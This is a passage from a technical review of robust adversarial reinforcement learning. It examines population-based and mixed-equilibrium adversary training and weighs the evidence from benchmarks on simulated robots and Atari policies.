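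| Random mass and friction | 2,662 | 1,636 | 3,864 | 3,656 | 6,743 | 3,613 |

Training against several adversaries gave a large benefit only on Hopper, and only in five of its eight held-out tests. In those five, agents trained against three adversaries earned average rewards of 2,080 to 2,240, compared with 1,140 to 1,200 for agents trained against one. In the other three, every agent trained against adversaries scored between 490 and 610, about the same as without any adversary, while agents trained on random masses and frictions scored about 1,700. On Ant, using several adversaries made almost no difference.

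Hopper's held-out score rose with the number of adversaries up to three and then roughly declined. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped at eleven because their machines ran out of memory. The total number of simulated steps stayed the same, so with eleven adversaries, each got only about 9,000 steps per round. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the agent learns to exploit these under-trained adversaries, but did not test this separately. The population took no more time than a single adversary because the computer can process the adversaries' networks in batches.

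### With exact adversaries, one is enough

Let θ be the agent's parameters and φ₁, …, φₙ those of the adversaries. RAP's stated objective is the average return over the population, with each adversary minimising its own part. No term contains two adversaries, so the minimum separates:

max over θ of min over φ₁, …, φₙ of (1/n) Σᵢ J(θ, φᵢ)
= max over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ min over φᵢ of J(θ, φᵢ)
= max over θ of min over φ of J(θ, φ).

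The last line is the ordinary problem with one adversary. If every adversary solved its inner problem exactly, the population would therefore have the same optimum as a single adversary, and the adversaries could differ only if their disturbances were equally harmful. The benefit of using a population in the experiments must come from imperfect training.

A simple version of the wind example shows how this can happen. Let the robot's lean *x* and the wind *w* both range from −1 (full south) to 1 (full north), and let the return be 1 − (x − w)²/4. A robot that leans fully north gets 1 in a full north wind and 0 in a full south wind. A robot that stays upright gets ¾ in either wind, which is the highest return it can guarantee.

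An exact adversary would always choose the wind that the robot is least prepared for. An adversary that takes small gradient steps may not find that wind. If it starts with a wind north of the robot's lean, a slightly stronger north wind does more harm, so it moves to w = 1 and stays there. A robot trained against only this adversary learns to lean fully north, which guarantees nothing.

In a population, the adversaries probably start on both sides. If each side is equally likely, the chance that all of them start on the same side is ¼ for three adversaries and 1/16 for five. With two in the north and one in the south, the robot's best lean is x = ⅓, which guarantees 0.56. This is less than ¾ because training rewards average performance against the population, but it is far better than 0.

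The improvement relies on the adversaries getting stuck. If they all found their exact best response, they would all answer x = ⅓ with a full south wind. The robot would then lean fully south, they would all switch to a north wind, and training would cycle just as it does with one adversary.

### Does the population approximate a mixed equilibrium?

Vinitsky and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their results. The population may approximate a mixed equilibrium, or it may raise the chance that at least one adversary is strong. They have no theory for choosing between these explanations, and they ask whether one adversary with a random input, which could represent a mixture by itself, would do as well.

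Mixing cannot help an exact adversary that sees the agent's policy, because an average of returns is never below the lowest one. Mixing matters when the agent trains against a frozen opponent. For example, leaning north raises the agent's return against a frozen north wind but not against a frozen mixture of both winds. The first explanation is therefore compatible with the separation argument if it concerns what the agent trains against rather than the problem's solution.

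Even so, RAP is a crude way to approximate a mixed equilibrium. It gives every adversary the same weight, so a population of three can't represent odds of 1 to 4. It also trains only one agent network. In the one-state game, a deterministic agent trained against two adversaries that play 1 and −1 does best by playing 1 or −1, for an average reward of 0.82. Its worst case is still 0.64, because the agent can raise it only by mixing its own actions.

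The failed swaps and the decline beyond three adversaries both support an explanation based on imperfect training. Vinitsky and colleagues describe the single-adversary result as a poor local optimum. The held-out rewards are weaker evidence about the cause, because an adversary that disturbs motor commands may not be able to reproduce the changes in friction.

Later methods change how the population forms or how much weight each member gets. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its method with RAP and with ROMANCE, which evolves a diverse set of attackers. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use a collection of dynamics models and more often sample the ones on which the current policy does badly. In the wind example, this would give the lone south wind more weight while the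 robot leans north. Kim and Sreenath combine this weighting with a separate adversary and report better results than earlier robust methods under dynamics outside the training range.

### Sampling policies with Langevin dynamics

Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, start from the mixed equilibrium and try to sample policies from it. Langevin dynamics is a way to draw samples by adding Gaussian noise to gradient steps. For an agent facing a fixed adversary, the update is

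θ′ = θ + η ∇J(θ) + √(2η) ε ξ,

where η is the step size, ε sets the amount of noise and ξ is a new standard Gaussian draw. If the steps are small and training runs long enough, it visits parameters with a frequency proportional to exp(J(θ)/ε²). Policies with high returns are common, but others still appear.

Representing a full distribution for each player would take too much computation, so the practical algorithm keeps one set of parameters per player:

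1. Start a copy of each player from its current parameters.
2. Take *K* noisy gradient steps with each copy against the other player's current parameters, and keep a running average of the parameters visited.
3. Move each player most of the way to its average.
4. Reduce the noise slightly and repeat. In the main experiments, *K* grows from 1 to at most 15.

The algorithm returns the final parameters, which describe a single policy, not a mixture. In the one-state game, the agent's equilibrium mixture puts probability 1/2 on each of a = 1 and a = −1. The average of these actions is a = 0, which guarantees a payoff of 0. Kamalaruban and colleagues say their examples are meant to show more stable training, not a better solution concept.

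In one example, the agent chooses θ, the adversary chooses ω, and the return is θ²ω² − θω. The agent can guarantee a return of 0 by choosing θ = 0. But if training starts with θω above ½, gradient steps in the limit of small step sizes end on the curve θω = ½, where both gradients are zero and the return is −0.25. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that noisy steps escape this curve on average. With η = 0.1 and ε = 1, two steps from θ = 1, ω = 0.5 lower the expected value of θω from 0.5 to about 0.489.

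The paper describes this as moving closer to the equilibrium at (0, 0), but the product θω does not measure distance. If no limit on θ and ω interferes, the noise in those same two steps raises the expected squared distance to (0, 0) from 1.25 to more than 2.05. The result shows that noise helps training leave a trap, but not that training reaches the equilibrium.

In the experiments, an adversary's action made up 10% of each executed action, as in the noisy model of Tessler and colleagues. On eight simulated tasks with five random seeds each, the method generally performed better with new masses than ordinary gradient steps or an extragradient method did. It also succeeded on the inverted pendulum, where the earlier action-robust method had failed. However, Kamalaruban and colleagues chose the best of 24 noise settings for their method and the best of only six for the others.

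Kamalaruban and colleagues also removed the adversary and kept the noise, with one noisy step per update. The resulting agents were about as robust as agents trained against an adversary with ordinary gradient methods, or more so. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the noise rather than from a mixed equilibrium. They recommend this version in practice because it takes much less computation.

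### Building a mixture from best responses

In a small problem, one can compute a mixed equilibrium directly. Rickard and colleagues describe a game in which the agent picks a deterministic policy and the adversary picks one of *N* sampled parameter values. With ten states and three actions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies, so 100 samples require computing about 5.9 million returns, one for each policy and sample. They consider this too much computation in general and instead train one randomised policy.

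The double oracle method, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, avoids listing every policy. It starts with a few policies for each player, solves the small game between them, and adds each player's best response to the other's mixture. In the bracing game, suppose it starts with "brace left" and "push from the left". The adversary adds "push from the right", and the robot then adds "brace right". The next solution is the equilibrium of the full game, in which each player chooses between its two policies with equal probability. Keeping the old policies prevents the cycle that occurs when each new policy replaces the last.

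Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), from 2017, use reinforcement learning to approximate the best responses. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, apply PSRO to robustness in a method called GRAD:

1. Measure the average return for every pairing of an agent policy with an adversary policy, and compute the equilibrium mixtures.
2. Train a new agent policy against adversaries drawn from the adversary's mixture, and add it to the agent's set.
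3. Train a new adversary against agents drawn from the agent's mixture, and add it to the adversary's set.
4. Measure the missing returns, compute new mixtures and go back to step 2. At the end, return the latest mixtures.

This adversary can change its disturbance only gradually. Each disturbance has a maximum size ε, and the change from one step to the next has a smaller limit, usually ε/5. At that limit, fully reversing a disturbance of size ε takes at least ten steps. The agent doesn't see the previous disturbance, so it has to act without knowing exactly which disturbances the adversary can choose next.

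Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium in tasks with a fixed number of steps and finitely many actions. Until it does, at least one player must add a deterministic policy that is not yet in its set, and only finitely many such policies exist. This argument also requires finitely many possible observations and disturbances. In the worst case, training has to add every policy. The proof does not cover the experiments, because they use neural networks and continuous actions.

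The tests used five simulated robots, and adversaries were trained from scratch against each frozen agent. When gradually changing disturbances distorted the agent's observations, GRAD's average reward was 45% higher than the strongest alternative's. When the adversary disturbed the simulated humanoid's actions, GRAD's lead was 40% for disturbances that changed gradually and 17% for those that could change freely.

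A trained adversary can miss the worst disturbances. Against WocaR, an earlier method for false observations, the trained adversary did more damage under a tight limit on how much the disturbance could change from step to step than under a loose one. An exact adversary could not have done more damage under the tight limit, because every disturbance it allows is also allowed under the loose one. The trained adversary did because the tight limit made the inner problem easier to search.

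The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the mixture, because GRAD trained for more steps than some of the alternatives. GRAD had 10 million steps on the three easier robots and 20 million on the two harder ones, while some alternatives that used alternating training had 2 million and 10 million. Training GRAD on one graphics processor took about 20 hours for an easier robot and 40 hours for a harder one.

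*DiffFP* (2025), which uses fictitious play, points out that limited computation forces population methods to stop training each best response early, so the population fills with under-trained policies. In *CyGym* (2025), a cyber-defence game, best responses are hard to find with reinforcement learning because a player can act on any subset of the devices in a network. The paper keeps the PSRO loop but finds best responses with a search guided by estimated action values instead.

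### Deploying a mixed policy

To use a mixture, the designer stores every policy with positive probability and draws one before each run. The guarantee applies to the average over draws, so a particular run can go badly. As in the bracing game, the guarantee no longer holds if the adversary sees the draw.

Drawing a new policy at every step is a different strategy. Suppose a robot crosses a gap in two steps and succeeds only if it leans into the wind at both. It can't sense the wind, and its policy has no memory. The table gives the chance of success that it can guarantee:

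| How the robot picks its lean | Wind stays on one side | Wind may turn between steps |
|---|---|---|
| Draws one side for both steps | ½ | 0 |
| Draws a side at each step | ¼ | ¼ |

Drawing once is better if the wind is constant, but it gives no guarantee if the wind can turn. The designer therefore needs to know how long real disturbances last before deciding how to randomise.

Randomising can also be hard to justify to the people affected. Grand-Clément gives the example of a medical policy that picks a patient's treatment partly by chance.

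An agent with memory doesn't need a set of stored policies, because it can pick a side at random on the first step, remember it and stay with it. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) proves more generally that, in robust problems where the agent sees only part of the state, mixtures of policies and policies that randomise as they go produce the same distributions over courses of play.

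On a longer walk in a steady wind, a robot with memory can do more than reproduce the mixture, because it can sense which way it is drifting and adjust its lean. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents had no memory, so they couldn't identify their adversary this way. The researchers suggest such identification as future work. GRAD's networks have memory, so part of their advantage against gradually changing disturbances may come from estimating the current disturbance.

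## Do the trained policies withstand untried perturbations?

Policies trained against an adversary often cope better with changed masses and friction than policies trained in an unchanging simulator, but often no better than policies trained on random masses and frictions. The result also depends on what the tester changes, since a policy that withstands strong pushes may fail when a body part becomes lighter or an image slightly brighter.

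### Three kinds of test

In a new-adversary test, the tester freezes the policy and trains another adversary against it, with the same points of attack and force limit, so the disturbances stay within the class used in training. The original adversary is a weaker test, because the agent has trained against it and that adversary may never have found the worst disturbance.

A physical test removes the adversary and changes properties such as mass or friction, usually for the whole run. Whether such a change is untried depends on the training. For example, a heavier torso is untried for an agent whose adversary only pushed its feet, but not for one that trained on random torso masses.

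An observation test changes what the agent perceives but not the physics, for instance by shifting a joint-angle reading or brightening a camera image.

Success in one test doesn't imply success in another. *Taming the Adversary* compares seven training methods on balancing a pole on a cart, with 20 random seeds each. One test applies a constant sideways force of 6 to the pole, although the adversaries that pushed the pole in training could use at most 2.5. Another scales the pole's mass by 0.25 to 4 and the cart's by 0.5 to 2. Neither test involves a learned adversary, old or new. The table gives average costs, so lower is better:

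| Training method | No change | Force of 6 | Worst combination of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.61 | 28.8 | 19.4 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.6 | 11.8 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.5 | 21.9 |
| Adversary sometimes replaces the action | 4.24 | 43.3 | 20.3 |
| Adversary blends into the action | 8.17 | 34.7 | 28.7 |
| Cost-to-disturbance ratio | 1.91 | 34.1 | 16.7 |

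Training on random masses gave the lowest cost when the masses changed and the highest under the large force. The training range included every test mass, so only the force was new. In all three columns, RARL did about as well as training without an adversary.

On the harder double pendulum, the ratio method did much better than the others, but mainly within the force limit of 5 used in training. Under a force of 4, its pendulum fell in 8% of runs, compared with 54% to 100% for the five main alternatives. Under a force of 6, its pendulum fell in 78% of runs, compared with 87% to 100% for the alternatives, though a force that large may be too much for any policy.

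### The original case for RARL

In 2017, Pinto and colleagues tested trained policies against new adversaries and under changed physical conditions. For each task, they trained 50 policies with RARL and 50 with the same learning algorithm but no adversary. The tasks were the pole on a cart, HalfCheetah, Walker2D, Hopper and Swimmer, a chain of three links that moves through a viscous fluid.

RARL helped even when nothing changed. Its average reward over the 50 policies was higher on all four tasks other than the pole, which both methods found easy. Between the best policies, the differences were smaller:

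| Training method | Pole on a cart | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 1,000 | 5,093 | 358 | 3,614 | 5,418 |
| RARL | 1,000 | 5,444 | 354 | 3,590 | 5,854 |

In the new-adversary test, the RARL policies kept more of their reward than the other policies did. But the RARL policies were trained against similar adversaries and the others were trained without any, so this result shows a benefit only against the kind of adversary used in training.

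The tests that changed mass and friction were more demanding, because RARL's adversary could only apply forces. Pinto and colleagues trained each policy with one mass (6.36 for HalfCheetah's torso, 3.53 for Hopper's and Walker2D's, and 4.89 for the pole) and tested it on a range of others. They also varied friction for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, and varied mass and friction together for the first two. They left Swimmer out because these changes hardly affect it. The ordinary policies lost much of their reward as friction moved away from its training value, while the RARL policies lost less. For most combinations of mass and friction, RARL's reward was much higher.

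These results support the hypothesis that robustness to forces carries over to physical changes. However, some of RARL's advantage may come from its policies being better even in the unchanged simulator. RARL was also compared only with an agent trained without variation, so the experiment can't show whether a learned adversary is better than random variation.

### Comparison with random variation

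Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *RRLS* with a standard set of tests, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite. They trained policies for five simulated robots and varied three physical parameters of each. With Walker, for example, friction ranged from 0.1 to 4, torso mass from 0.1 to 5 and thigh mass from 0.1 to 6. The tests covered an evenly spaced grid of these values, and the values stayed fixed during each run. Every method used the same underlying algorithm, TD3, with ten seeds and five million training steps.

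The comparison includes RARL, the noisy-action game of Tessler and colleagues, training on random parameters, and M2TD3, the method that tracks several candidates for the worst parameters. To combine results from different robots, Zouitine and colleagues rescaled each score:

(score − score without an adversary) / (M2TD3's score − score without an adversary).

Training without an adversary therefore scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. "Worst" refers to the worst point on the grid and "average" to the whole grid:

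| Task | RARL, worst | RARL, average | Noisy actions, worst | Noisy actions, average | Random parameters, worst | Random parameters, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.44 | 0.69 | −0.25 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 1.65 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.13 | −1.30 | −0.10 | −0.58 | 1.07 | 2.31 |
| Hopper | 0.50 | −0.99 | −0.31 | −0.85 | 0.86 | 2.08 |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.44 | 0.47 | −2.22 | −0.83 | 0.04 | 1.15 |
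| Walker | 0.12 | −0.35 | −0.04 | −1.08 | 0.57 | 1.22 |
| Mean of the five | 0.33 | −0.30 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0.52 | 1.68 |

RARL had a better worst case than training without an adversary on all five tasks, but a lower average on three. On Hopper, its average reward was 276, compared with 733 for training without an adversary and 1,688 for training with random parameters. Zouitine and colleagues say such policies may be of little practical use.

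Training on random parameters had the highest average score on every task, and a higher worst-case score than RARL on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. The paper's text says RARL did better on these three tasks, but the table and raw scores show the opposite. M2TD3 had the highest worst-case score on every task except HalfCheetah, where training on random parameters was slightly ahead.

M2TD3 and the random-parameter agents had already trained on the parameter ranges used in the test. The suite's interface for methods like RARL also lets the adversary set physical parameters within those ranges, so RARL's adversary here was probably much better matched to the test than the original one, which applied forces. Only the noisy-action agents and those without an adversary clearly faced untried changes.

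The noisy-action agents did well against the adversary they trained with but poorly on the grid. Their average reward on Hopper was 3,140 against that adversary and 340 over the grid. On HalfCheetah, the averages were 10,990 and 1,389. Zouitine and colleagues did not train new adversaries, so the higher figures may overstate how well these agents withstand disturbed actions.

The poor results for RARL show that training against an adversary can be worse than varying the parameters at random. The earlier population experiments had a similar result: training with random masses and frictions gave the highest held-out rewards on two of three robots. The RARL results don't directly contradict those of Pinto and colleagues, who used a different learning algorithm, limited the adversary to forces and compared RARL with a weaker alternative.

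Random forces are a closer substitute for an adversary that applies forces. On the double pendulum in *Taming the Adversary*, training with random forces did almost as well as training with the ratio method's learned adversary when the masses changed. The average costs were 1.28 and 0.89, a difference within the variation between seeds. Under a constant force of 2, the learned adversary was clearly better, with a cost of 0.62 against 2.54. It therefore helped mainly against forces, the kind of disturbance it had produced in training.

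### Newly trained and optimal attackers

New-adversary and physical tests can give very different results for the same training method. Wu and colleagues ran both in their later paper, on critic consistency. Agents trained with the rationality curriculum averaged a return of 498 on a pole-balancing task against newly trained adversaries, but only 295 over the range of physical changes. A designer who ran only the new-adversary test would have missed this drop, although some of the physical changes may have been too hard for any policy.

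*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) studies an adversary that sees the agent's action before moving. The agent is a Decision Transformer, a sequence model that learns from recorded play to predict which action goes with a given target return. The model can be fragile because a high return in the records may be due only to the adversary playing badly.

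An earlier method labels each action with its return after the adversary's most damaging reply, but ignores the probabilities of chance events. In the main example of Tang and colleagues, two actions each earn 8 for certain. After a third action, the adversary's most damaging reply leads to a state worth 5 with probability 0.9 and one worth 15 with probability 0.1, so the action is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. The earlier method can value it at 15 because some recorded runs were lucky, and so it wrongly chooses this action over the two worth 8.

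The new method, called CART, averages over chance before it takes the adversary's minimum:

Q(s, a) = min over b of E[ r + V(s′) ], where V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a).

Here *b* is the adversary's reply. Apart from discounting, this is the Bellman equation for the turn-based game that matches sa-rectangular sets. The sequence model then learns to predict actions from these values instead of the recorded returns.

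Tang and colleagues tested CART on five small synthetic games. They assumed that the adversary played optimally, so they didn't need to train one. CART had the highest average worst-case return and the least variation. The training data came from 100,000 runs in which both players moved at random, and covered every possible course of play, so the adversary had no untried moves. The games also didn't involve robots or changes in physics. The experiment supports the new way of estimating values, but it doesn't show whether CART withstands unfamiliar conditions.

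### Changes to what the agent sees

An agent trained against false observations plays a different game from the one in RARL, because its adversary can't alter the dynamics. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested policies trained this way on Atari games, where the observation is the screen image.

Korkmaz tested policies trained with SA-DDQN and RADIAL, two methods that protect against tiny changes to individual pixels. SA-DDQN penalises the network if a small change could make it prefer a different action. RADIAL computes upper and lower bounds on each action's value under such changes, and penalises overlaps that could lead to a worse choice. Korkmaz changed the images in ways that need no knowledge of the policy, such as brightening, blurring, rotating or shifting them. The changes were the same for every policy, so the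 tests involved no retrained attacker.

In one set of tests, Korkmaz applied changes at strengths already tried on ordinary policies. Most of these changes ruined all the policies. In the game BankHeist, shifting the image by one pixel in each direction caused at least 98% of the possible loss in score for every policy. Blurring was an exception, causing 0.3% of the possible loss for the SA-DDQN policy, compared with about 98% for the RADIAL and ordinary policies.

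Tests at varying perturbation strengths provide evidence that adversarial training can make policies more fragile. When Korkmaz added between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel, the performance of an adversarially trained policy collapsed almost completely, while the ordinary policy was hardly affected. Adversarially trained policies were also less robust over wide ranges of contrast, rotation and compression artefacts.

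Korkmaz suggests an explanation based on spatial frequency, which measures how fine an image's detail is. Attacks on individual pixels mainly add fine detail, whereas changes in brightness and contrast affect coarse structure. Training focused on one frequency band may make the policy more vulnerable in another. The experiments don't test this mechanism directly, and the blurring result shows that adversarial training doesn't make policies more vulnerable to every natural change. The experiments also provide little evidence about an adversary that pushes a robot, because none of the training altered the dynamics.

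Andam and colleagues tested against stronger attackers, training three kinds separately for each policy. One learns the value of the policy's actions and uses it to find damaging false observations, while the other two use reinforcement learning to train an attack policy. The test is thorough and the attackers are new, but the agents had already trained against false observations, so high scores don't show how well the agents would perform with a heavier torso.

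Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Gymnasium* that researchers usually design a robust policy for one type of disruption and test it in an environment they choose themselves. Their benchmark has more than 60 tasks and can disrupt the observed state, the observed reward, the action or the environment, at every step or less often. They report that existing algorithms often fall short on hard tasks even when only one of these is disrupted. One of the benchmark's attackers is a large language model that takes a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returns a false state. It responds to what happens during the run but is not trained against the final policy.

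### How far the evidence goes

Results vary widely across random seeds. On HumanoidStandup, Zouitine and colleagues report raw worst-case scores of 71,901 for M2TD3 and 67,822 for RARL, with standard deviations above 21,000. With ten seeds each, the gap is only about 0.4 times its standard error, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. Random parameters have a much clearer advantage over M2TD3 in average score on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper.

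With five seeds, only large differences are convincing. On Walker, the later method of Wu and colleagues scored 46 points higher than the curriculum against new adversaries. That gap is about 1.6 standard errors if the published spreads are standard deviations, as their later paper labels them. Their earlier paper gives identical figures for the curriculum but labels the spread a standard error, which would reduce the gap to about 0.7 standard errors. The two papers share results for RARL and the curriculum on Walker and Cheetah, so they are not independent replications.

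Studies keep using the same few simulated robots. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which adds planning to an already trained agent, still varies Hopper's torso mass and friction as Pinto and colleagues did. Its stated reason, to avoid picking perturbations that favour its own method, is a good one. But researchers have known this test since 2017 and can develop methods with it in mind. A method that does well on it may not do well when, for example, a motor command is delayed.

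Some researchers, including Andam et al. and Vinitsky et al., also choose agents or training settings using perturbations close to those in the final test. The separate tuning and test sets described earlier would reduce this problem.

Few of these studies used physical robots. Lutter and colleagues did in their swing-up experiments, with mixed results. *ADAPT* (2026) tests a humanoid robot that receives an estimate of the outside forces acting on it. In simulation, the test forces reached 60 newtons, above the training maximum of 40. On the real robot, an operator pushed the torso and shoulder by hand, and the researchers hung weights of 1 to 4 kg from one hand. The robot coped better with the estimate than without it. This is evidence from untried conditions on hardware, but it concerns the force estimate, so it can't show whether training against an adversary would have helped.

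### What caused the failures?

A policy may be brittle because the uncertainty set was wrong, because the adversary missed the worst disturbance, or because training was unstable and never reached a good policy. Most experiments change more than one of these at once.

The clearest sign of a wrong uncertainty set is a policy that copes with the disturbances it trained on but fails under conditions that another policy can handle. The noisy-action agent on HalfCheetah fits this pattern, earning 10,990 against its own adversary but 1,389 over the grid of physical changes, where agents trained on random parameters earned 6,170. Its adversary could disturb only the motor commands, so the uncertainty set is the most likely cause of the failure. Testing the agent against a new adversary would show whether it was robust to disturbed actions, and the case would be stronger if it was.

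Korkmaz's brightness test supports the same conclusion. The ordinary policy could still play the game after the change, and the training had not targeted that kind of change. Training against the wrong set of perturbations explains why it failed to help, but not why the trained policy did worse than the ordinary one. The training must also have had some side effect, such as the shift in sensitivity that Korkmaz proposes.

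To isolate the effect of an unfinished adversary, an experiment has to keep the uncertainty set fixed and change only the search. Tanabe and colleagues came close when they adapted RARL so that its adversary chose physical parameters from the same ranges as M2TD3's. They treat the two methods as optimising the same objective in different ways, and attribute the difference in results to that. But RARL's adversary chose the parameters according to the current state, so it could change them during a run, while M2TD3 kept them fixed. As in the hill example, this gives RARL's adversary a larger set of dynamics. The comparison therefore rules out a mismatch between forces and masses as an explanation for the difference, but not the effect of the rectangular hull.

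*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) provides better evidence about the search. It trains the agent on a series of ordinary tasks with fixed parameters, and in one version a grid search finds the worst parameters for the current policy. Over ten seeds, that version's normalised worst-case score was on average about twice M2TD3's, although a version with a different search method did poorly on Ant. M2TD3 had therefore missed much better policies. The new method changes the agent's training as well as the search, so the whole gain can't be credited to a more thorough adversary. Its grid search also imitates the one that Tanabe and colleagues use for scoring, which may give the method an advantage in the test. The grid search becomes impractical when many parameters vary.

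*Taming the Adversary* provides the best evidence that the training process matters. Its ratio method and RARL used the same network architecture and applied forces to the same part of the double pendulum, with the same limit. Under a constant force of 4, which both adversaries could have produced, the ratio method had an average cost of 2.63 and RARL 5.13. A difference in the permitted forces can't explain this gap. However, the ratio method rewards its adversary differently, so it may have done better because training was steadier or because it optimized a different balance between cost and force. No new adversaries were trained against the final policies, so it is also unclear how much worse either policy could do within the limit.

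RARL's failure on HalfCheetah in the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite is harder to diagnose. Its average reward was −74 against its own adversary and 207 over the grid, so the robot had hardly learned to run. The random-parameter agents' results showed that the conditions on the grid were manageable. Unstable training could explain RARL's result, but so could an adversary that made the training game much harder than the test by changing the parameters during a run. Training the same agent against an adversary that must keep its parameters fixed for each run would help separate the two explanations.
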